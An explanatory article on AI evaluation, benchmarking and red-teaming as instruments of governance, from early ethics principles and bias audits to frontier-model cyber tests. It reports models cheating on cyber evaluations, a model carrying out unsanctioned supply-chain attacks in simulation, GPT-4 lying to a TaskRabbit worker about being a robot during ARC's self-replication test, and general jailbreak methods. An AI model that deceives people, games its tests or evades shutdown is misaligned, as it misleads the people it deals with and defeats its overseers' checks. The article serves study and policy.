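# Evaluation, benchmarking and red-teaming as instruments of AI governance

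## What evaluations, benchmarks and red-teaming are, and how a result becomes a decision

AI evaluation is the structured testing of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, and what its developer's precautions stop it from doing. Companies, governments and independent researchers use these tests to decide whether a model should go on sale, to whom, and with which restrictions. The tests that matter most for public policy are those of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. These models acquire their abilities in training, and some of those abilities surprise their developers, as Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues pointed out in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023).

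Around 2019, AI governance, the rules and institutions that steer how people build and use AI, consisted mostly of published principles. By late 2026, much of it depended on test results.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets anyone compare models. Red-teaming is an attempt, by people or programs, to find a system's weaknesses by making it fail or cause harm. "Evaluation" is the broader term, covering benchmarks, red-teaming and tests that fit neither description well.

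### Help with cyberattacks, tested in three ways

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for testing whether a model could help people break into computers. It contains 898 tasks built from real software flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome family of browsers, and 193 in the Linux kernel. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it act over many steps, receives the flawed code and an input that triggers the flaw. It must turn this into a working attack that runs code with privileges it should not have, and use that code to fetch a secret string, the "flag", that only such code can read. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt and rejects any success that came through a different, easier flaw. With two hours per task and the usual software defences off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157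 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, and Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, solved 15.

A real intrusion requires an attacker to complete many steps in sequence. To test whether models can do this, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Testers can see where in the attack a model stops, which a count of solved puzzles does not show.

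A red team tests the model as the public would use it, with its refusals switched on. The testers ask for help with an attack, and when the model declines they rephrase, invent a professional pretext, split the request into harmless-looking pieces, or let a program generate thousands of variants. They report either a working bypass for the developer to close or how long they tried without finding one. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These are prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many requests. Wang and colleagues instead ran their main experiments with safeguards disabled, because they wanted to find the limit of the models' ability. The two approaches can therefore produce quite different results for the same model.

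### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". This definition separates having an ability from displaying it. A poor score may reflect a refusal, a clumsy prompt or a missing tool rather than a lack of ability.

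Propensity is what a model tends to do when it has several options. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that others rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This finding is about propensity rather than skill, because a model equally able to carry out such attacks might never do so without being asked.

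Propensity is the harder of the two to establish. For example, Shevlane and colleagues noted that a model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is weak evidence of how it would behave if it had a real chance to prevent a shutdown. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) extends the objection to tests that present a written scenario and grade the reply, because replying to a scenario is different from acting in a working environment.

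Safeguard tests measure whether refusals, filters and access limits hold. Usage varies, and *Safe for Whom?* (2025) classifies red-teaming as capability evaluation because red-teamers find out whether a model will assist with harmful tasks. When making decisions, it helps to keep safeguard tests separate from capability evaluations, because a developer that tests only the guarded model cannot tell a harmless model from a dangerous one behind a good filter. Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it misbehaves. Safeguards and the model's propensity to misbehave are considered only after that, as reasons why the assumption may be wrong.

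### Uplift and elicitation

Capability scores measure the model alone, but much of the fear is about what people could do with it. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Researchers usually assign participants at random to two groups, give one group the model, and leave the other with ordinary resources such as a search engine. The uplift is the difference in performance between the groups. A model that does very well on exam questions may add little for people who could have looked up the answers, while one with modest scores may help a novice past the one step that would have stopped them.

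Such studies are slow and need many participants, so analysts sometimes estimate uplift instead of measuring it. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* describes a method that its developers applied in nine models of AI-aided cyberattack. They break an attack scenario into factors, estimate the risk without AI, and ask experts how far a measurable indicator, such as a benchmark score, should shift each factor. The result is a probability of damage that depends heavily on the experts' opinion of what the indicator means.

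Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the common techniques: better prompts, tools such as a command line or internet access, picking the best of several answers, a scaffold (software that organises the model's work into steps), and several copies of the model that criticise one another. According to AISI, research has found gains comparable to those from using five to twenty times as much computing power in training.

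The budget for the test itself matters as much. Evaluators count it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8 per cent of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and no model finished "The Last Ones" on less than 30 million. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is a lower limit on the model's ability. Under one developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the result of any single round of elicitation is also a lower limit. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that if a claim about a model's capabilities omits the elicitation, it is a claim about one testing configuration.

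### From threat model to consequence

Turning a concern about a model into a decision begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause which harm, by what steps, and where the model would help them. For example, a small criminal group might already have a foothold in a company's network and want to control all of it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) puts this step before designing any tests. Threat models can miss important threats because nobody can list every route to serious harm, and Shevlane and colleagues noted that a highly capable model may find routes of its own.

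Evaluators then need a measurable proxy, because they cannot have the model attack a real company. In an example from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), evaluators cannot watch an amateur try to build a bioweapon, but they can test whether the model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on the synthesis of a pathogen. For the criminal group, "The Last Ones" is a fair proxy, but it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure, and many well-known tests have turned out to have little of it.

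The most common error at the elicitation stage is to try less hard than an attacker would. The right amount of effort depends on the threat model, since a lone novice and a state agency differ in skill, subject knowledge and computing power.

The score can mislead even when the proxy is good. A model may take a shortcut. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Test questions may also leak into training data, so that a high score reflects memory more than skill. Or the test may be too easy for the strongest models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* bases its estimates for long tasks on only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even under a deliberately tight token limit, so the suite cannot distinguish it from a stronger model.

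A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a company or a law requires extra safeguards or other action. Thresholds are usually described in words, such as meaningful help to a novice attacker, so somebody must decide which test score corresponds to the description. Developers also cannot test continuously, so a model may cross a threshold between two rounds of testing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the usual remedy, a safety buffer, in which the developer sets a warning level some months, or some amount of training, before the real threshold. AISI's experience shows why a buffer is prudent, since a later version of Mythos Preview, under the same name, completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts.

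The last link is the action taken in response to a result. Shevlane and colleagues listed delaying or pausing a training run, changing the training methods, building a smaller model, and restricting or withholding release. This link fails if nobody acts, or if decision-makers trust a good result too much and release a risky model.

### What ten or fifty attempts can show

Long agent tests are expensive, so evaluators often report a handful of runs, and chance then plays a large part. Suppose that a model fails an attack 50 times out of 50. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of 50 straight failures is (1 − *p*)^50. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8 per cent. This is the 95 per cent upper bound: at any higher success rate, a clean sheet of 50 failures would turn up less than one time in twenty. (A two-sided interval puts the limit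 at 7.1 per cent.)

An attacker with a 5.8 per cent chance of success per attempt has, by the same equation, a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. An evaluator needs about 300 failures in a row to push the upper bound below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to push it below 0.1 per cent. Wang and colleagues put the average cost of GPT-5.5 at roughly 35 dollars per task, so 3,000 runs of one task would cost more than 100,000 dollars.

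AISI's first result for Mythos Preview was 3 successes in 10 attempts, which gives an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent. If the true success rate were at the lower end, three or more successes would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time; if it were at the upper end, three or fewer would be equally rare. The later version's 6 in 10 gives an interval of about 26 to 88 per cent. The two intervals overlap substantially, so these counts alone do not establish that the model improved. AISI had other evidence, including the later version's success on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before.

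The 3 in 10 result shows that the model can complete the attack, and a single genuine success would have been enough to show this. Showing that a model cannot do something is harder, because the claim also covers every prompt, tool, budget and attacker that the testers did not try. The calculation above does not account for these, since it assumes independent runs of one set-up. When the first version of Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial control systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A developer that wants to argue that its model lacks a capability must therefore show that its testers pushed hard enough and that the model was not hiding what it could do, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Evidence that a model has a capability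 also needs checking, for shortcuts and unrealistically easy targets, but this is easier.

### Who tests, and what they may see

In first-party testing, the developer examines its own model. It has the deepest access and knows the design best, but it also has a commercial interest in the result. In commissioned testing, the developer hires an outside firm, and the contract may determine what the firm examines and publishes. An independent third party chooses its own questions but usually needs the developer's permission to access a model before release. Government testers can bring classified knowledge and, where a statute provides for it, legal powers, though AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 as voluntary collaboration.

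Real projects mix these types. Academics designed *ExploitGym*, but staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-authored the paper, and Anthropic collaborated on the runs of Mythos Preview. Knowing who paid, who chose the tests and who could stop publication is more informative than the label "third-party".

Access varies as widely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths:

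- Black-box access lets testers send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words.
- White-box access opens the model fully, including its internal activations and the means to train it further.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for a company's training data, source code, logs and organisational documents. It also puts custom training of the model in this category, whereas Charnock and colleagues count it as white-box access.

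A model's outputs can reveal a danger. Access to its internals helps testers search for abilities that ordinary prompting misses, and access to the developer's records lets them check whether the developer did what it says it did. Testers also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They concede that deeper access has drawbacks, including the risk of leaking trade secrets or ways to bypass safeguards, and the staff time needed to supervise visitors. They think developers can probably manage these with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and other methods used in audits elsewhere. That seems plausible for most of these drawbacks, but a way to bypass safeguards is hard to contain once it has leaked.

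### When a test governs

A test becomes an instrument of governance when someone is bound to act on the result. The publication of *ExploitGym* obliged nobody to do anything, and AISI's April post on Mythos Preview ended with advice to organisations to keep their software up to date. The same results would be binding if a policy required a developer to withhold any model that scored above a stated level, or if a law enforced by a regulator did. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that evaluations should feed into risk assessments that "inform (or bind)" decisions, but only a binding assessment obliges anyone to act. The source of the obligation also matters, because a company can rewrite its own policy but not a statute.

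A binding rule must also specify who bears the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records a disagreement about this. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety, as firms in other high-risk sectors do. If a model failed at a dangerous task in all fifty test runs, its release could proceed under the first rule. The second rule would block the release if the tolerated success rate were 1 per cent, because fifty runs are too few to show that the model's rate is that low.

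## 2016 to early 2023: ethical principles and the first attempts to check them

Between 2016 and 2019, companies, governments and professional bodies published dozens of statements about how people should build and use AI. One of the best known came from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, which published 23 principles after a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Under the safety principle, AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their working lives, "verifiably so where applicable and feasible", but it does not specify who should verify this or how. In May 2019, forty-two countries adopted the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. These cover inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. Under them,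 organisations should also manage risk at every stage of a system's life. Like the Asilomar principles, they have no legal force.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI, 88 per cent of them published after 2016. Companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. No value appeared in all 84 documents, but the most common, transparency, appeared in 73. Justice and fairness appeared in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

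The documents had more terms in common than definitions. Under "transparency", some recommended that developers disclose source code, while others recommended explanations in non-technical terms. Proposals for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profits, and companies tended to suggest technical solutions. The United States and the United Kingdom produced more than a third of the collection, and no African or South American country had issued a document of its own.

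### The comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that this consensus hid deep disagreement. The guidelines had settled on principles close to those of medical ethics, which gave them credibility. He thought the resemblance was misleading because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty, which legally requires them to put the patient's interests first. Company managers owe that duty to shareholders. Medicine also has centuries of argument about what a good doctor does, whereas AI developers come from many disciplines and may never see the people their systems affect. Medicine has ethics committees, precedents and review boards for applying principles to particular cases. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, while an engineer expelled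 from a computing society can keep working.

Mittelstadt's comparison is weaker where he credits medicine's good conduct to its long professional history. The Nuremberg Code set out rules for experiments on people in 1947, but the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated, ran until 1972. Congress passed the National Research Act two years later, and ethics review of such research became a legal requirement. Mittelstadt conceded that principles had not fully succeeded in medicine. He also cited a meta-analysis which found that professional codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. This evidence supports his conclusion, but it suggests that the fourth difference matters most. That is more hopeful for AI, because a legislature can create sanctions long before AI developers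 could build up a professional tradition.

AI developers may also be more like drug companies than doctors, because an AI model is a product that one organisation makes and many others use. To get a drug approved, a company has to show a regulator the results of trials; it cannot rely on the Hippocratic oath. Mittelstadt's proposed remedies included licensing developers of high-risk systems and independent ethical auditing. Licensing has made little progress since, but auditing had already begun.

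### Gender Shades and the re-audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial software that predicts a person's gender from a photograph. The existing benchmarks for such software consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6 per cent in one and 86.2 per cent in another). A product could therefore score well while misclassifying most darker-skinned people.

The two researchers built a more balanced set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled each face by gender and by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology, and ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. Overall error rates ranged from 6.3 to 12.1 per cent. The highest error rates appeared only when the researchers broke the results down by gender and skin type together.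 IBM's product was wrong for 20.3 per cent of women and 22.4 per cent of darker-skinned people, but for 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

They sent each company its results before publication, and all three released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding two companies the first study had not named: Amazon and Kairos, a smaller US firm.

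| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 (error, %) | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 (error, %) | Darker-skinned women, 2018 (error, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | 34.5 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 0.3 | 17.0 |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5 |

Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points at the three companies named first. The test set contains about 270 darker-skinned women, so the number Microsoft's product misclassified fell from roughly 56 to about 4, far too large a drop to be due to chance.

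The evidence that public naming caused the improvement is good but incomplete. Amazon and Kairos serve as a rough comparison group, and their high error rates suggest that the industry was not simply getting better on its own. But nobody had measured them in 2017, so their rate of progress is unknown. The named companies also knew which kind of photograph they had failed on, so better results on well-lit official portraits do not establish that the software works equally well on other images.

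Amazon disputed the findings, arguing that guessing gender is a different task from recognising a face. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition product, and IBM left the general-purpose face recognition business. Two years later, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw its gender-guessing feature. No law required these changes. Mittelstadt had warned that reputational pressure works only while the public is paying attention. An auditor who depends on that pressure therefore has to keep finding problems the public cares about.

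### Model cards, internal audits and verifiable claims

Outside auditors could only test products already on sale. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed that developers publish their own test results in a short document released with each model. A model card lists the uses the developer intends, the uses it advises against, the data behind the tests, and the results for each relevant group and combination of groups. Raji and Gebru co-wrote the paper, and the breakdown of results follows the approach of *Gender Shades*. The system cards that developers now publish with frontier models are longer documents that grew out of the same idea.

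The weakness of model cards is that the developer chooses the tests and writes the card, and can publish one without running any tests. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and most often left the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact empty.

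Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, described how a company could audit a system before launch. Most of them worked at Google. Their process has five stages:

- Scoping: the auditors establish what the system is for, which of the company's principles apply, and what harm it could do.
- Mapping: they identify who built the system and who will be affected, and interview the people involved.
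- Artifact collection: they gather the records of development, including model cards and documentation of the data.
- Testing: they try to make the system fail and rank the failures by likelihood and severity.
- Reflection: they compare the results with the principles and draw up a plan to reduce the risks, which may include abandoning the product.

The process addresses the translation problem Mittelstadt had raised, because it turns a principle such as fairness into a required document or test result at each stage. As with other first-party testing, however, management may overrule the auditors or keep their report private.

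Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) addressed that problem in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which had 59 authors from companies, universities and civil society. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements that could be false and that outsiders could support or challenge with evidence. A developer could meet this standard by saying that an outside team spent four weeks trying to extract personal data from its model and failed, but not by saying that it takes safety seriously. The report recommended ten mechanisms. Four were institutional: third-party audits, red-teaming, rewards for people who find bias or safety flaws, and shared records of incidents. The others concerned software and hardware, such as audit trails and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. Several of these proposals needed money or access that nobody had yet agreed to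 provide.

### HELM and the problem of comparison

By 2022, large language models were hard to compare because each developer picked its own benchmarks, and some prominent models had no test in common. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions. Models had previously been tested on an average of 17.9 per cent of HELM's core scenarios, each of which combines a task with a type of text. HELM raised this to 96 per cent.

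Besides accuracy, HELM's seven metrics include calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to typing errors, toxicity, and efficiency. One of the fairness tests rewrites questions from standard American English into African American English and checks whether the model's accuracy falls. This gives a numerical measure of fairness, a value that 68 of the 84 guidelines had endorsed, but the measure is narrow, since a model could pass and still treat people unfairly in other ways.

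All thirty models tested in HELM are now long out of date. HELM mostly tested short answers to written prompts, so its results provided little information about agents. It also had no pass mark.

### NIST's four functions

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, as Congress had instructed. The framework is voluntary and applies to all kinds of AI. Its definition of an AI system is partly adapted from the OECD's, so the principles had some influence on later work, though mostly on its vocabulary.

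The framework divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture, and supports the other three. "Map" means establishing what a system is for, where people will use it, and whom it could harm. "Measure" means testing and monitoring the risks found in mapping, quantitatively where possible and qualitatively otherwise. "Manage" means deciding what to do about those risks, including whether to go ahead with the system.

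A company that screens job applicants with software might use "Map" to identify a risk that the software favours men, "Measure" to compare outcomes for men and women, and "Manage" to decide whether to fix, restrict or drop the tool. It would already have used "Govern" to settle who could make that decision.

Under "Measure", organisations should involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system, and should document the risks that they cannot or will not measure. Without this documentation, a reader may mistake an untested risk for an absent one. Later testing programmes took up both demands. When the US government turned to frontier models later in 2023, it asked NIST to write guidance on testing and placed its new testing institute at NIST, so this part of the framework became a starting point for federal policy.

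NIST let each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so two companies could get the same measurement, make opposite decisions, and both be following the framework.

### Local Law 144

New York City went further and made a test compulsory. Its Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, bars employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set 5 July 2023 as the start of enforcement, according to its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

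The main measure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is the selection rate of one group divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose that a tool screens 200 white and 50 Black applicants, and that 60 of the white and 11 of the Black applicants advance. The selection rates are 30 and 22 per cent, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 22/30, or 0.73. US regulators have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb, the "four-fifths rule", and treat a lower ratio as a sign of possible discrimination. If one more Black applicant had advanced, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8, so in a group this small one applicant's result can determine whether the ratio falls below the threshold.

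Missing data can distort results more than small numbers do. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits and found that 83 per cent lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The researchers calculated how far the ratios could move if all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group. With 25 such applicants in the example, the Black selection rate could range from 11/75 to 36/75, and the impact ratio from 0.49 to 1.6. In the real audits, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption. The researchers acknowledged that the assumption is extreme; if the unidentified applicants resembled the identified ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Some auditors had not used real applicants, and at least one generated the scores with a random-number function, so those scores gave no information about the tool.

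The law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no pass mark, so they may keep using a tool whatever the ratio is. They also have wide discretion over whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, a tool that produces a score is covered only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer may therefore need an audit for software that another employer can use without one. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules also leave open whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

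Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for the audit results as job applicants would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 published audits and 13 notices. The 373 employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such tools or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. An outsider cannot tell these cases from violations, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

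Nearly all of the 386 impact ratios in the audits they found were above 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of audits. The two findings are compatible because an audit typically contains about thirty ratios. If 2 or 3 per cent of ratios were low and were spread randomly, about half of all audits would contain at least one. Neither study can correct for audits that employers did not publish. Several auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have an incentive to do this, because the fine is 500 to 1,500 dollars per violation per day, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help a plaintiff in a much more expensive discrimination case.

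Enforcement depended on complaints, but applicants seldom know which software screened them or how much weight the employer gave it. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. DCI Consulting, which sells these audits, reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city promised to improve.

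A bad ratio now has more serious consequences because of a different law. In December 2025 New York State amended its Human Rights Law to recognise discrimination claims based on a practice's effects, whatever the employer intended. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that an employer who keeps using a tool after an audit shows a disparity now runs a greater legal risk. This gives employers a reason to fix their tools, but also another reason not to publish their audit results.

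The city department has gained a larger budget and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). More inspectors will not solve the problem of scope, because the department must still establish how much weight an employer gave a score before it can demand an audit. Inspectors also cannot easily reach the companies that build the tools. Most employers lease their software, and often neither they nor their auditors can examine the model or its training data. The later state laws on frontier developers avoid this problem by regulating the developer directly.

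## 2022 to 2025: red-teaming of language models becomes public policy

New York's bias audit applies one formula to one kind of software, but a chatbot can fail in ways nobody has listed in advance. Developers of language models therefore needed a more open-ended test, and they borrowed one from the military and computer security. In the 1960s the US military began to use "red team" for the side that played the Soviet Union in simulations, while a "blue team" played the United States, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). Security engineers later used the name for people who attack their own organisation's computers as a real adversary would.

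*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended red-teaming for AI, mainly to study hacking with AI and attacks that fool machine-learning systems. Microsoft had already withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016, after hostile users got it to send racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers.

### Attacks written by models and by people

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at DeepMind, Google's AI company, wanted to catch failures like Tay's before release. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* describes how they automated the testing of a chatbot built on DeepMind's Gopher model. One language model wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier (a smaller model trained to recognise offensive dialogue) flagged the bad answers. In the simplest version, the first model wrote half a million questions, and the classifier flagged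 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7 per cent, as offensive.

The researchers then trained the question-writing model with a reward for each offensive answer its questions drew. The share of questions that succeeded rose above 40 per cent, but 78 per cent of the questions now contained the same word, because the training had settled on one pattern that worked. A high success rate can therefore mean that a red team has found a single weakness many times. The method also misses any harm that the classifier fails to recognise. Perez and colleagues recommended using it alongside human testers. Paid human attackers had asked mostly different questions, and 36 per cent of theirs were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3 per cent of those from the simplest automated version.

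For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic paid 324 US crowdworkers to talk to an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly, and collected 38,961 attacks. The twelve models tested covered three sizes and four kinds of protection, and the workers did not know which model they were talking to. At every turn they picked the more harmful of two replies. Anthropic trained a scoring model on these choices and used it to measure harm and build safer assistants.

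Models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of reply people prefer, became harder to attack as they grew larger, but the other types showed no such trend. An assistant that drafted sixteen replies and showed the least harmful one was the hardest to attack, although it often stayed harmless by being evasive. A model given only sample dialogues of good behaviour was no harder to attack than an unprotected one. In Anthropic's earlier work, the same dialogues had looked effective on a fixed set of test prompts. The fixed test had overstated the protection, which is good evidence for using live attackers.

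Ganguli and colleagues also asked reviewers to judge 1,000 of the conversations, and found that people often disagreed about what counted as a successful attack, so the success rate of such an exercise depends noticeably on who judges it. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. If raters count 35 per cent of attacks as successes, roughly the share that the attackers claimed, a kappa of 0.49 means that two raters give the same verdict on about 77 per cent of conversations, compared with 55 per cent by chance.

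The crowd's attacks also had gaps. About 50 people wrote 80 per cent of them, and some reused a template because Anthropic paid by the task. Nobody tried to obtain malicious code, although the models' training data included Python programs. Most workers probably could not tell whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work. Anthropic's staff found successful kinds of attack that do not appear in the dataset. The company weighed the risk that somebody would use the dataset to train a more harmful model, then published all of it and called on other developers to share their findings.

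### The tests before GPT-4's release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and that month began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, in fields that included chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and education. According to the system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), testers who researched questions about unconventional weapons finished sooner with GPT-4 than with a search engine, in some cases by several hours and with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI reported no random assignment, so this was an informal comparison rather than an uplift study. The testers could not get the model to design new biochemical substances. It could explain some software flaws but was poor at turning them into working attacks. Models such as Claude Mythos Preview no longer have this weakness.

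OpenAI acknowledged that its experts were mostly highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its choice of testers probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside non-profit whose evaluation team later became the independent evaluator METR, tested for a more speculative risk, that GPT-4 could keep itself running and spread without human help. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this system, given a little money and an account with a model provider, could earn more, copy itself to new servers and become harder to shut down. It tested parts of this task separately, such as setting up another language model on a new server. It concluded that the versions it tested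 were ineffective at the whole task.

In the best-known episode, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked for help with a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. According to METR's record of the test, the researchers set the task of hiring someone and provided the login details. The model wrote the lie itself, but the episode is weak evidence that it would have got that far without help.

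ARC's negative result is also weak. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and it never had the version that OpenAI released. That version could process more text at once and solved problems better, and limits in both areas had held earlier versions back. The system card states that ARC would need to test the final model, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could make "a reliable judgement". OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 without this further work, and no rule made the release depend on ARC's findings. ARC published its own account, *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (METR, 2023), three days later.

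### The White House commitments of July 2023

Four months later, on 21 July 2023, President Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight voluntary commitments at the US government's request. According to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), one was to use red-teaming to check models for misuse, risks to society and threats to national security.

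According to JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI*, the testing could be internal, external or both, so a company could keep its promise using only its own employees. The commitments were not binding, and they covered only models more powerful than the best then available, which excluded GPT-4. They set no minimum testing effort and specified no result that would require a company to withhold a model. The companies also promised to work with standards bodies, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), but hardly any agreed standards existed at the time.

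### DEF CON 31

The White House had meanwhile backed a contest open to anyone at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Over two and a half days in August 2023, 2,244 people attacked eight language models. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the developers as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised the contest, and the White House science office helped to design it.

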